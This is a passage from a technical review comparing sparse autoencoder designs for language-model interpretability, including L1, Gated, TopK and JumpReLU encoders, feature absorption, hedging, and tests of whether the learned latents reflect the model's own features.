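where A and B are constants. The slope of this penalty is A when the latent is near zero, just as with an L1 coefficient of A, but it approaches zero as the latent grows. The penalty therefore discourages weak activity without reducing strong latents much. With A = B = 1, a feature of strength 2 gives a latent of 1.96 instead of 1.5, while a feature of strength 0.5 still gives zero.

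The tanh penalty improved the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but the latents were much harder to interpret. Many more of them fired often, and the most frequent fired on over 10% of tokens. Anthropic varied both constants widely and tried several changes to the autoencoder, but none of this fixed the problem.

One possible explanation is that an L1 penalty keeps latents from firing often because it also penalizes large activations. In its simplest form, this explanation implies that a large enough tanh penalty would also remove the frequent latents, but it did not. Anthropic set the tanh penalty aside, though it still expected that good reconstructions would require solving shrinkage.

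### Separating the threshold from the value

Like the L1 penalty, a negative encoder bias makes activations too small. With a ReLU, the bias stops interference from activating the latent, but it also lowers the latent's value when the feature is present. If the encoder row gives 2 when the feature is present and up to 0.5 when it is absent, a bias of −0.5 removes the interference but reduces the 2 to 1.5.

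The main successors to the L1 autoencoder can all apply a threshold to a latent without shrinking the values above it. In the table, zᵢ is the latent's value before the activation function.

| Design | Latent i is non-zero if | Its value | Sparsity term in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | zᵢ > 0 | zᵢ | λ × sum of latents |
| Gated | a separate gate value πᵢ > 0 | a separate estimate | λ × sum of positive gate values |
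| TopK | zᵢ is among the k largest for the token | zᵢ | none |
| BatchTopK | zᵢ is among the largest in the batch | zᵢ | none |
| JumpReLU | zᵢ > θᵢ, a learned threshold | zᵢ | λ × number of non-zero latents |

### Gated autoencoders

Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the L1 penalty but limited it to the part of the encoder that decides which latents fire. Their encoder is

π = W_gate(x − b_d) + b_gate

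f = 1[π > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_d) + b_mag)

where 1[π > 0] is a list of ones and zeros showing which gate values are positive, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each row of W_mag is a positive multiple of the matching row of W_gate, so the design needs only two extra numbers per latent. In the example above, a gate bias of −0.5 keeps out the interference, while the magnitude path has no bias and returns the full 2.

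The loss has three terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(π)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

The one-or-zero decision has no useful gradient, so the first term cannot train the gate. The third term trains it by running the decoder a second time, with the positive gate values in place of the latents, and measuring the error of that reconstruction, x̂_gate. The gate values still shrink, but the autoencoder does not use their sizes in its output.

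The second decoder pass increases compute by up to 50%, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the L1 autoencoders 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. They tested the MLP neurons of a one-layer model and several sites in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. The gated design had a γ close to 1 and a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered at nearly every site. At many sites, it matched the L1 autoencoders' loss recovered with half the L0.

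Correcting the latents' values explains little of this gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of a trained L1 autoencoder and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap. The L1 penalty must therefore also worsen the encoder directions, the decoder directions, or both.

Another test suggests that the difference between L1 and gated autoencoders comes mainly from the encoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoders and used an iterative solver to choose the latents for each dictionary. The best L1 dictionary was then about as good as the best gated one, but it came from an autoencoder with an L0 of about 99, compared with about 20 for the gated one. Dictionaries trained with a stronger L1 penalty did worse, even when the solver used few latents. The researchers caution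 that the gap in L0 may be exaggerated, because L1 autoencoders tend to have many barely active latents.

### A fixed number of active latents

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI removed the L1 penalty in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, first released in 2024). They introduced the TopK encoder described earlier, f = TopK(W_e(x − b_d)), to language models, using an idea that Makhzani and Frey proposed in 2013. Apart from the auxiliary term for dead latents, the loss is ‖x − x̂‖², so it does not penalize large activations.

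Choosing k is also easier than choosing λ, because k sets L0 directly. *Mind the Tail* (October 2026) reports an example from autoencoders trained on an image model. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the L1 version's L0 from 151 to 7. The BatchTopK versions, with k set to 16 and 32, had L0s of 16.04 and 32.12.

On language models, Gao and colleagues found that TopK had lower reconstruction error than the L1 autoencoder at the same L0, and that the gap widened as they added latents. TopK and the gated design had about the same reconstruction error. TopK's advantage was larger when they measured how much the reconstructions harmed the language model's predictions. They also tested whether single latents could detect 61 known properties of text, such as sentiment, and TopK generally did better than L1.

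To test for shrinkage, they kept the same latents active on each input and searched for the activation values that minimised reconstruction error. These values were higher on average than the encoder's in L1 autoencoders but not in TopK autoencoders, where the corrections were also smaller. As in DeepMind's test, using the better values closed only part of the gap between the two designs.

Reconstructions were still far from complete without the L1 penalty. The largest TopK autoencoder, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

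A weakness of TopK is that it uses k latents on every token, however simple the token is. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the largest values across a whole batch, so k is the average number of latents per token. For example, suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with values 5, 4 and 3 and the other with values 1, 0.3 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token, and 1 and 0.3 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the batch, which are all three from the first token and the 1 from the second.

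After training, a BatchTopK autoencoder has to work on single tokens, so a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch. Bussmann and colleagues estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over many batches. In one trained autoencoder, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80 per token. In their experiments, BatchTopK had lower error than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, but they did not include an L1 autoencoder or test interpretability.

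### A learned threshold

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues give each latent its own threshold θᵢ and penalise the number of active latents:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero latents)

With a single direction, switching off a latent of value θ adds θ² to the error and removes a penalty of λ, so the best threshold is √λ. At λ = 0.25 the threshold is 0.5, the same as with an L1 penalty at λ = 1. A feature of strength 2 now gives a latent of 2, instead of the 1.5 it gives with the L1 penalty.

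The count is not differentiable, which was the original reason for using an L1 penalty. For any one input, moving θᵢ slightly almost never changes the loss. The average loss over all inputs does change smoothly, because a slightly higher threshold switches off the latents just above it. Its slope with respect to θᵢ is

(average of 2θᵢdᵢ · (x − x̂) where zᵢ = θᵢ, minus λ) × (how densely the values of zᵢ lie around θᵢ)

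The first part is the reconstruction that a higher threshold would lose, and λ is the penalty it would avoid. Training estimates this slope from inputs whose zᵢ falls in a narrow window around θᵢ. Too narrow a window makes the estimate noisy, and too wide a window biases it. The sparsity term trains only the thresholds, so no penalty pushes down the values of active latents.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with Gated and TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B. At the same L0, JumpReLU harmed the language model's predictions less than Gated did, and about as much as TopK or slightly less. They did not train an L1 baseline, so the improvement over L1 is inferred from the earlier comparisons.

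*AbsTopK* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation for these results. JumpReLU and TopK each give the best latents for a given z when the penalty is on the number of active latents. A plain ReLU does so when the penalty is L1 with a weight close to zero. But this analysis of the ReLU leaves out the negative encoder biases of a trained L1 autoencoder, which act as a threshold but also shrink the activations.

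### Whether the new latents are easier to interpret

To evaluate the gated design, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had raters score 342 latents from 0 (uninterpretable) to 2 (interpretable). The raters were the researchers or their colleagues, and in most cases they did not know which design a latent came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The difference was clear only for MLP outputs, where it was 0.40. In *Jumping Ahead*, raters found JumpReLU, Gated and TopK latents about equally interpretable.

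After seeing the tanh penalty fail on this point, Anthropic ran its own comparison of Gated, TopK and L1 autoencoders in June 2024. It confirmed that the Gated and TopK versions had a much better trade-off between L0 and squared error than its L1 version, even though it had spent less effort tuning the first two. It also counted how many latents fired often.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Latents firing on over 1% of tokens | Latents firing on over 0.1% |
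|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

In a blind rating of 100 latents, Anthropic found no discernible difference between the designs in how consistent or complex the latents' meanings were. The raters did not see the weakest activations, because these looked different enough to reveal the design, so the study left out the range in which the designs differ most.

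Gao and colleagues found some evidence of an improvement there. They used an automatic method to describe each latent as a set of short token patterns. The patterns accounted for more than 1.5 times as large a share of a latent's activations for TopK as for L1, and were only slightly more likely to match text on which the latent did not fire. This suggests that TopK latents have fewer stray activations.

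Latents that fired very often remained a problem at high L0. With k = 100, Anthropic found dozens that fired on more than 10% of tokens and were mostly uninterpretable. In *Jumping Ahead*, TopK and JumpReLU also had more of these latents than the gated design, but never more than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 80 of 131,072. Anthropic concluded that frequent latents are a common result of reducing shrinkage and do little harm if L0 is low, which the better trade-off makes practical. It added that its tanh results might not have been as bad as it had thought.

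### The L1 autoencoder in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic then returned to the tanh penalty. Its January 2025 recipe combines JumpReLU with the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(tanh(4f₁‖d₁‖) + … + tanh(4f_m‖d_m‖))

plus a small penalty on latents that do not fire, which gives them a gradient and greatly reduces the number of dead latents. Since tanh(4) is 0.999, any latent that contributes a length of 1 or more to the reconstruction costs almost exactly λ. The penalty is therefore close to a count. Anthropic suggests a final λ of about 20 and raises it from zero over the whole of training, instead of over the first 5% as before.

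SAEBench compares the L1 design with its successors. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and scored them on eight metrics. The L1 autoencoders scored worst on loss recovered but about as well as the others on unlearning, which tests whether suppressing certain latents removes the model's knowledge of hazardous biology without damaging its other knowledge.

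Matryoshka BatchTopK, which also requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own, was the best design on five of the eight metrics. Its reconstruction was slightly worse than that of most designs. A better trade-off between L0 and error, the main evidence for replacing L1, is therefore a poor guide to the other metrics. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that SAEBench scores vary substantially between training runs, which makes small differences between designs hard to detect.

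Decode Research's guide to SAELens labels the L1 autoencoder a "legacy architecture", along with Gated and TopK, and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for better performance. But it calls the L1 version easy to train and a good starting point for understanding the method. JumpReLU is harder to train, and the guide suggests using at least 2 billion tokens when training it with DeepMind's original loss.

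Some recent papers present the L1 loss as the standard one but train a different type of autoencoder. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose JumpReLU for a public collection of autoencoders on the Qwen3 models because earlier work had found it slightly better than Gated and TopK. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) gives shrinkage as the drawback of L1 and uses TopK.

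Researchers who still train L1 autoencoders mostly do so for comparison. Chanin included them among five designs in a study of benchmark reliability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers four designs, including the standard ReLU design, on Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), ReLU autoencoders are both a baseline and a starting point for training a new activation function. The adaptive elastic net is an exception because it is meant to improve the L1 penalty.

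Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas use an L1 autoencoder to steer a language model. They adjust the latents of the model's attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. They want sparse latents so that each adjustment affects only a few directions. TopK or JumpReLU could also provide this sparsity. Their method feeds the decoded latents back into the model, so any shrinkage would also weaken the queries the model uses.

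## 2024 to 2026: whether the objective finds the model's own features

Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders remove most of the shrinkage, but a latent can have the right size while its decoder column points in the wrong direction. A low loss shows that a dictionary rebuilds the activations fairly accurately from small latents. It does not show that the columns match the language model's features, because the true features do not always give the lowest loss, even when there are only two of them.

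### One latent for two features

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, each of length 1, and both are present with strength 1. A dictionary with a column for each feature reconstructs the activation vector with two latents of value 1, which add up to 2. A single column halfway between d₁ and d₂, (d₁ + d₂)/√2, needs one latent of value √2, or about 1.41. With λ = 0.4, and every latent shrunk to the value that minimizes the loss, the losses are as follows.

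| Code for d₁ + d₂ | Latents | Squared error | λ × sum of latents | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| One latent for the pair | 1.21 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

If the features also occur separately, the dictionary still needs columns for d₁ and d₂, so the pair takes up a third column. That column lowers the loss by 0.19 whenever both features are present. A column for a new feature, perpendicular to the others and also of strength 1, would lower it by 0.64 whenever that feature was present. Using the column for the pair therefore lowers the average loss more if the pair occurs more than about 3.3 times as often as the new feature. Feature frequencies in language probably vary far more than that, so a common pair can easily displace a rare feature.

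The one-pass encoder does not prevent this. If the first latent has encoder row d₁ − d₂ and bias −0.2, it is 0.8 when only its feature is present and zero when both features are present. If the latent for the pair has encoder row 1.21(d₁ + d₂) and bias −1.21, it is zero unless both features are present.

Demian Till raised this problem in 2024, and *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested it. Each input had one feature from each of two pairs, as if every object were either a circle or a triangle and either red or green. A small network compressed the four features into a plane, placing each pair at opposite ends of an axis, with the two axes at right angles. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty and columns of length 1 mostly learned the diagonals between the axes, so a latent stood for a combination such as "red circle". No choice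 of learning rate or λ reliably prevented this. Penalising similarity between columns did not help either, because the diagonals are just as far apart as the true directions.

The autoencoders learned the diagonals even more cleanly when the two strengths varied independently, which Anders and colleagues found strange. The L1 penalty is still slightly lower for the diagonals in that case. If each strength is uniform between 0 and 1, the latents add up to 1 on average with the true directions and to 0.94 with the diagonals. When 75% of the inputs contained only one feature, more autoencoders found the true features, but some still did not. The same calculation then gives averages of 0.63 for the true directions and 0.77 for the diagonals. Since the objective favoured the true directions, those failures probably came from training getting stuck.

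A penalty on the number of active latents also favours a latent for the pair if the two strengths rise and fall together, because one latent then replaces two. If the strengths vary independently, a typical input needs two latents with either set of directions, and only the L1 penalty favours the diagonals.

The toy model is unusually favourable to learning combinations of features, because its four features form only four combinations. Two groups of 100 features each would form 10,000 combinations, each rare. Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to learn the individual features in such cases.

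### Absorption

A dictionary can also go wrong without using an extra column if one feature occurs only when another does. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) trained L1 autoencoders with four latents on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 kept the right column but stopped firing when feature 1 was present, and the column for feature 1 became a mixture of both features' directions.

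The reason is the same √2 as before. One mixed latent represents both features with a lower L1 penalty than two separate latents, and the mixture doesn't raise the loss on other inputs because feature 1 never occurs alone. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and prove that it lowers the loss in this setting.

In an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, trained on activations from Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S but did not fire on " short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder column had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing this latent damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter more than removing any other. After researchers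 removed the "starts with S" component from its column, removing the latent had no significant effect.

Absorption also occurs without an L1 penalty, because any pressure to use fewer latents encourages it. The autoencoder in the example uses a JumpReLU, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not remove it.

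### Hedging

Narrow dictionaries have a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces to the reconstruction error. If a dictionary has a column for one feature but none for a correlated feature, training can reduce the error by mixing some of the missing feature's direction into the existing column.

In a simple example, an autoencoder has a single latent and its inputs are built from two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs, and both occur together on 10%. With tied weights, no biases and no penalty, the best column is tilted about 17° from the first feature towards the second. This column matches neither feature, but its average squared error is 0.07, compared with 0.10 for a column aligned with the first feature. Chanin and colleagues computed the loss for this case with L1 coefficients of 0 and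 0.1, and the same column was best with both. The second feature never occurs without the first, so mixing it in does not make the latent fire more often.

A larger L1 penalty helps when the features are only weakly correlated. In one test, the second feature occurred on 20% of inputs that contained the first feature and 10% of those that didn't. The autoencoder mixed the two directions at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but learned the first feature correctly at 0.1. A mixed latent would also fire when the second feature occurred alone, and with a large enough coefficient, the penalty on those activations outweighs the improvement in reconstruction from mixing. If the features are negatively correlated, the latent's column includes a negative component of the second feature, and a larger penalty does not remove it.

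The decoder bias changes too. When the features were independent, the latent was correct, but b_d pointed along the missing feature with a length of 0.2, equal to that feature's frequency. This is because, as shown earlier, the best b_d is the average of what the latents do not reconstruct.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. If an old column had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should move along the new latent's direction. They compared this movement with the movement in autoencoders that received no new latents, and subtracted the movement along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. Hedging seemed worse in BatchTopK autoencoders than in L1 ones, as the toy results would suggest.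 Since absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries, no width avoids both problems.

### The wrong number of active latents

A dictionary with enough columns can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire. The 50-feature experiment described earlier showed this with an L0 of five instead of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested an L0 that was only slightly too low. With five features and a true L0 of 2, they started an autoencoder at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8. Training mixed part of the fifth feature into the columns for the other four, which were correlated with it. When the correlation was negative, the columns acquired a negative amount of the fifth feature. They suggest that on a real model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

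In the 50-feature data, too low an L0 affected every latent. Too high an L0 also gave mixed directions, though many latents were still correct.

On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, their test for mixed columns pointed to an L0 of about 200, and classifiers built on a few latents also worked best near that value. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. There may be no single correct value, however, because at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

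These experiments used BatchTopK and JumpReLU, so the cause is the limit on active latents, not the L1 penalty. An L1 autoencoder with too large a λ also has too few active latents, so it should be susceptible to the same problem. But L1 discourages some positive mixtures, so the size of the effect could differ.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives several of these failures from the objective, without assuming anything about how the data arose. He studies the loss used here, with an L1 penalty, non-negative latents, columns of length 1 and a decoder bias. The main difference from a sparse autoencoder is that the latents can take any non-negative values, as in the lasso, instead of coming from a ReLU encoder.

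His central result is a condition that every local minimum must meet. For two latents i and j, let c be the cosine between their columns and m_j the average value of latent j. Among the inputs where latent i is zero, the ratio f_j/m_j must be

- at most 1 − c on some input, and
- at least 1 − c on some input.

Suppose latent i represents "dog", latent j represents "labrador", and their columns are perpendicular, so that 1 − c is 1. Every labrador is a dog, so f_j is zero whenever f_i is zero. The ratio therefore never reaches 1, and the pair cannot be part of an optimal dictionary. This holds at every angle unless the columns are identical. A dictionary can meet the condition by splitting "dog" into separate breeds, or by absorption, where the "dog" latent fires only for dogs that have no latent of their own.

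A second condition concerns features that the dictionary leaves out. If it has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", an optimal "dog" column must include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. This mixing of a general feature with a specific one is called hedging.

Dorrell also considers dictionaries of unlimited size. If an input activates two latents with different columns, a new column pointing at that input gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. Columns therefore keep splitting until there is one for each direction from b_d in which data lie. In the notation used here, new latents stop helping only once every reconstruction is within λ/2 of its input. With a small λ, each input's loss is then about λ times its distance from b_d, so the best b_d is the geometric median, which Bricken and colleagues used as its initial value.

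New latents in a larger dictionary are weak evidence that the language model has more features, because the objective would produce them even if the model had no additional features.

The conditions do not strictly apply to a ReLU encoder, because it may be unable to make the change that would lower the loss. Dorrell therefore checked an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small. He found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text like the autoencoder's training data. He did find violations on French and German text and on code, mostly where one latent fired only when another did. The first result is consistent with the theory, though any two latents that often fire separately easily meet the conditions.

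### Random transformers as a control

Latents can be easy to interpret even if the language model has learned nothing. An early sign of this came when Bricken and colleagues used a shuffled transformer as a control, and its latents scored higher than those of the trained transformer.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a larger version of this control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the following versions of each model:

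- the trained model
- the model at the start of training
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same random model with the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding

Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream and sampled 100 latents from each. A language model explained each latent, then judged whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones where the latent fired. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. On the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with noisy embeddings scored close to 0.5. The random versions scored relatively lower on the smallest models. Training on ten times as much data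 gave similar results for the two models they retested.

In the random models, most latents responded to only one or a few tokens, such as "small" or "tasks", even in later layers. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some still had explanations that worked well, such as one for economic development. A latent for a single token is easy to explain, so it can score as high as a more abstract one. This could also explain the result for the shuffled transformer.

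A reasonable defence of the autoencoders is that a random network still carries information about which token it received, so latents for single tokens may describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility and do not claim that autoencoders fail on trained models. They also cite Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), who found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing transformers than in random ones, but reply that useful concepts in chess need not be rare in the way that words are. The experiment mainly undermines the use of a high average explanation score as evidence that a dictionary has found anything the model learned.

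### Agreement between training runs

If the objective had a single best solution and training reached it, two runs on the same activations would give the same dictionary. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* compares runs that differ only in their random seed. It counts a latent as shared if its encoder row and dictionary column both have cosine similarities above 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other run.

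Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty on images of handwritten digits shared no latents between runs when the encoder and decoder started from unrelated weights. When the encoder started as the decoder's transpose and the decoder columns had a fixed length, 48% of latents had a similar column in the other run, but under 2% met the stricter test for shared latents. TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M also shared under 2%. Adding a penalty on the squared weights raised the shared fraction to about 35% of surviving latents, but only about a tenth of the dictionary survived. A smaller dictionary might have been just as repeatable without the extra penalty.

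*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) reports much higher agreement, using 4,096 latents on the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M. The paper pairs the columns from two runs one to one, then measures their average cosine and, of the latents active in either run on the same input, the share active in both.

| Design | Cosine, artificial data | Overlap, artificial data | Cosine, Pythia-160M | Overlap, Pythia-160M |
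|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 11% | 0.81 | 40% |
| TopK with negative latents allowed | 0.94 | 49% | 0.87 | 63% |
| The same, with a penalty on overlap between columns | 0.93 | 49% | 0.86 | 53% |
| The same, with a five-step encoder | 1.00 | 100% | 0.80 | 38% |

With 40 latents active in each run, an overlap of 40% means about 23 match. The ordinary TopK design probably does badly on the artificial data because half the true amounts are negative. The five-step encoder, based on LISTA (described earlier), gave almost perfect agreement on the artificial data but the lowest agreement on Pythia. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle is training more than the form of the encoder.

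They also prove two theorems, the first of which shows that agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the latents. For example, take four columns in a plane, at 0°, 27°, 63° and 90°. The point (1, 1) is the sum of the outer two with values of 1 each, or of the inner two with values of about 0.75 each. Both codes have the same reconstruction error, but the L1 penalty is lower for the inner pair, whose values add up to about 1.49 instead of 2. The theorem therefore does not show that an L1 autoencoder would be ambiguous here.

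The second theorem gives conditions under which two runs must nearly agree:

1. Both autoencoders reconstruct almost every input with an error of at most ε, using k active latents.
2. The columns active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular.
3. The sets of active latents vary enough that no two latents always fire together.
4. For each set of active latents, their values vary freely enough to fill a region of k dimensions.

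The two dictionaries and their latents then match, apart from order and sign, and the remaining differences shrink to zero as ε does. Nelson and colleagues checked the argument in the proof language Lean, found that their original fourth condition was too weak, and replaced it.

The theorem allows a ReLU encoder but does not cover training with L1, because it assumes a loss with only the squared error and a fixed limit of k active latents. Even with perpendicular columns, an L1 penalty leaves an error of λ²/4 for each active latent, so ε cannot approach zero unless λ does. The errors of the autoencoders on Pythia were also far from zero, at 15% to 18% of the activations' squared length. The theorem also guarantees only repeatable results, so if absorption lowers the loss in every run, every run can learn the same absorbed latents.

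### Reasoning as a test case

Researchers often look for latents that are more active on one kind of text than another. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity makes this search likely to find superficial cues. They model an activation vector from a passage of reasoning as

x = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait". The vector g is random and represents the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. It is spread evenly over k − 1 directions perpendicular to v₁ and to one another, and its average squared length is 1. The dictionary consists of exactly these k directions, and the latents are the lasso solution. Their theorem says that the expected squared length of the recovered variation is at most

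b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b).

With a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and 100 directions of variation, u is 2 and the bound is about 5%. The bound is this low because the soft threshold is 0.2, while the variation has a typical size of only 0.1 along each direction. The cue has a strength of 1, so it keeps a value of 0.8 after thresholding. With 400 directions, the bound is below 0.01%.

The theorem does not include a ReLU encoder, but the bound also holds for one when the columns are perpendicular, because a bias of −λ/2 then gives the lasso solution with non-negative latents, which recovers even less of the variation. The fixed dictionary is a more important restriction, since a trained, overcomplete dictionary could have columns for common phrasings. Ma and colleagues also assume that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one, the penalty would preserve it as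 easily as the cue. They present the theory as motivation for their experiments.

Researchers tested 22 combinations of language model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text and found the tokens that activated each one most. They then inserted a few of those tokens into text without reasoning, which activated 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model wrote text without reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrased real reasoning so that it no longer did. No latent passed every test.

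The results are good evidence against calling a latent a "reasoning feature" just because it is more active on reasoning text. But the criteria are strict. A latent must not respond to typical reasoning words and must stay active under any paraphrase that keeps the logic, so one that fails might still play some part in reasoning.

### Causal effects and usefulness

The best evidence that the latents are the model's own features is that changing them can change what the model does, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Such effects are much less common among latents chosen at random. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports adding the columns of 300 random live latents to the residual stream of Pythia-70M. A language model judged that the output moved towards the latent's supposed meaning in 6.3% of 900 trials. The weight penalty raised this to 13.0%,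 counting only latents with a usable explanation. Pythia-70M is very small and the test used one fixed strength, so the rates could be higher in larger models or at other strengths.

A causal effect also does not show that a latent matches a single feature. If a model's real features were "red" and "circle", a latent for "red circle" would still make it produce both red things and circles. The latent for "short" had a strong effect on spelling because it had absorbed part of another feature. Such experiments show that the model uses the direction, but not how it divides the space into features.

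Some researchers do not think a dictionary has to be unique. Rajamanoharan and colleagues value any decomposition that is faithful, sparse and interpretable, and Chanin and colleagues think it depends on context whether one latent for the letter L is better than separate ones for "L" and "l". The results on Pythia-160M give this view some support. Classifiers built on a few latents were right 90.9% of the time with ordinary TopK and 90.6% with the version that allowed negative latents, even though the second was much more repeatable.

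Nelson and colleagues object that if two runs give different accounts of a model's mechanism, they cannot both be correct. This matters more to someone who relies on a latent as a detector than to someone who wants ideas to test. Chanin and colleagues give the example of deceptive behaviour, which a latent would have to track completely. If a more specific latent has absorbed some of the cases, the general one will miss them, even if it looks correct on every example a researcher checks.
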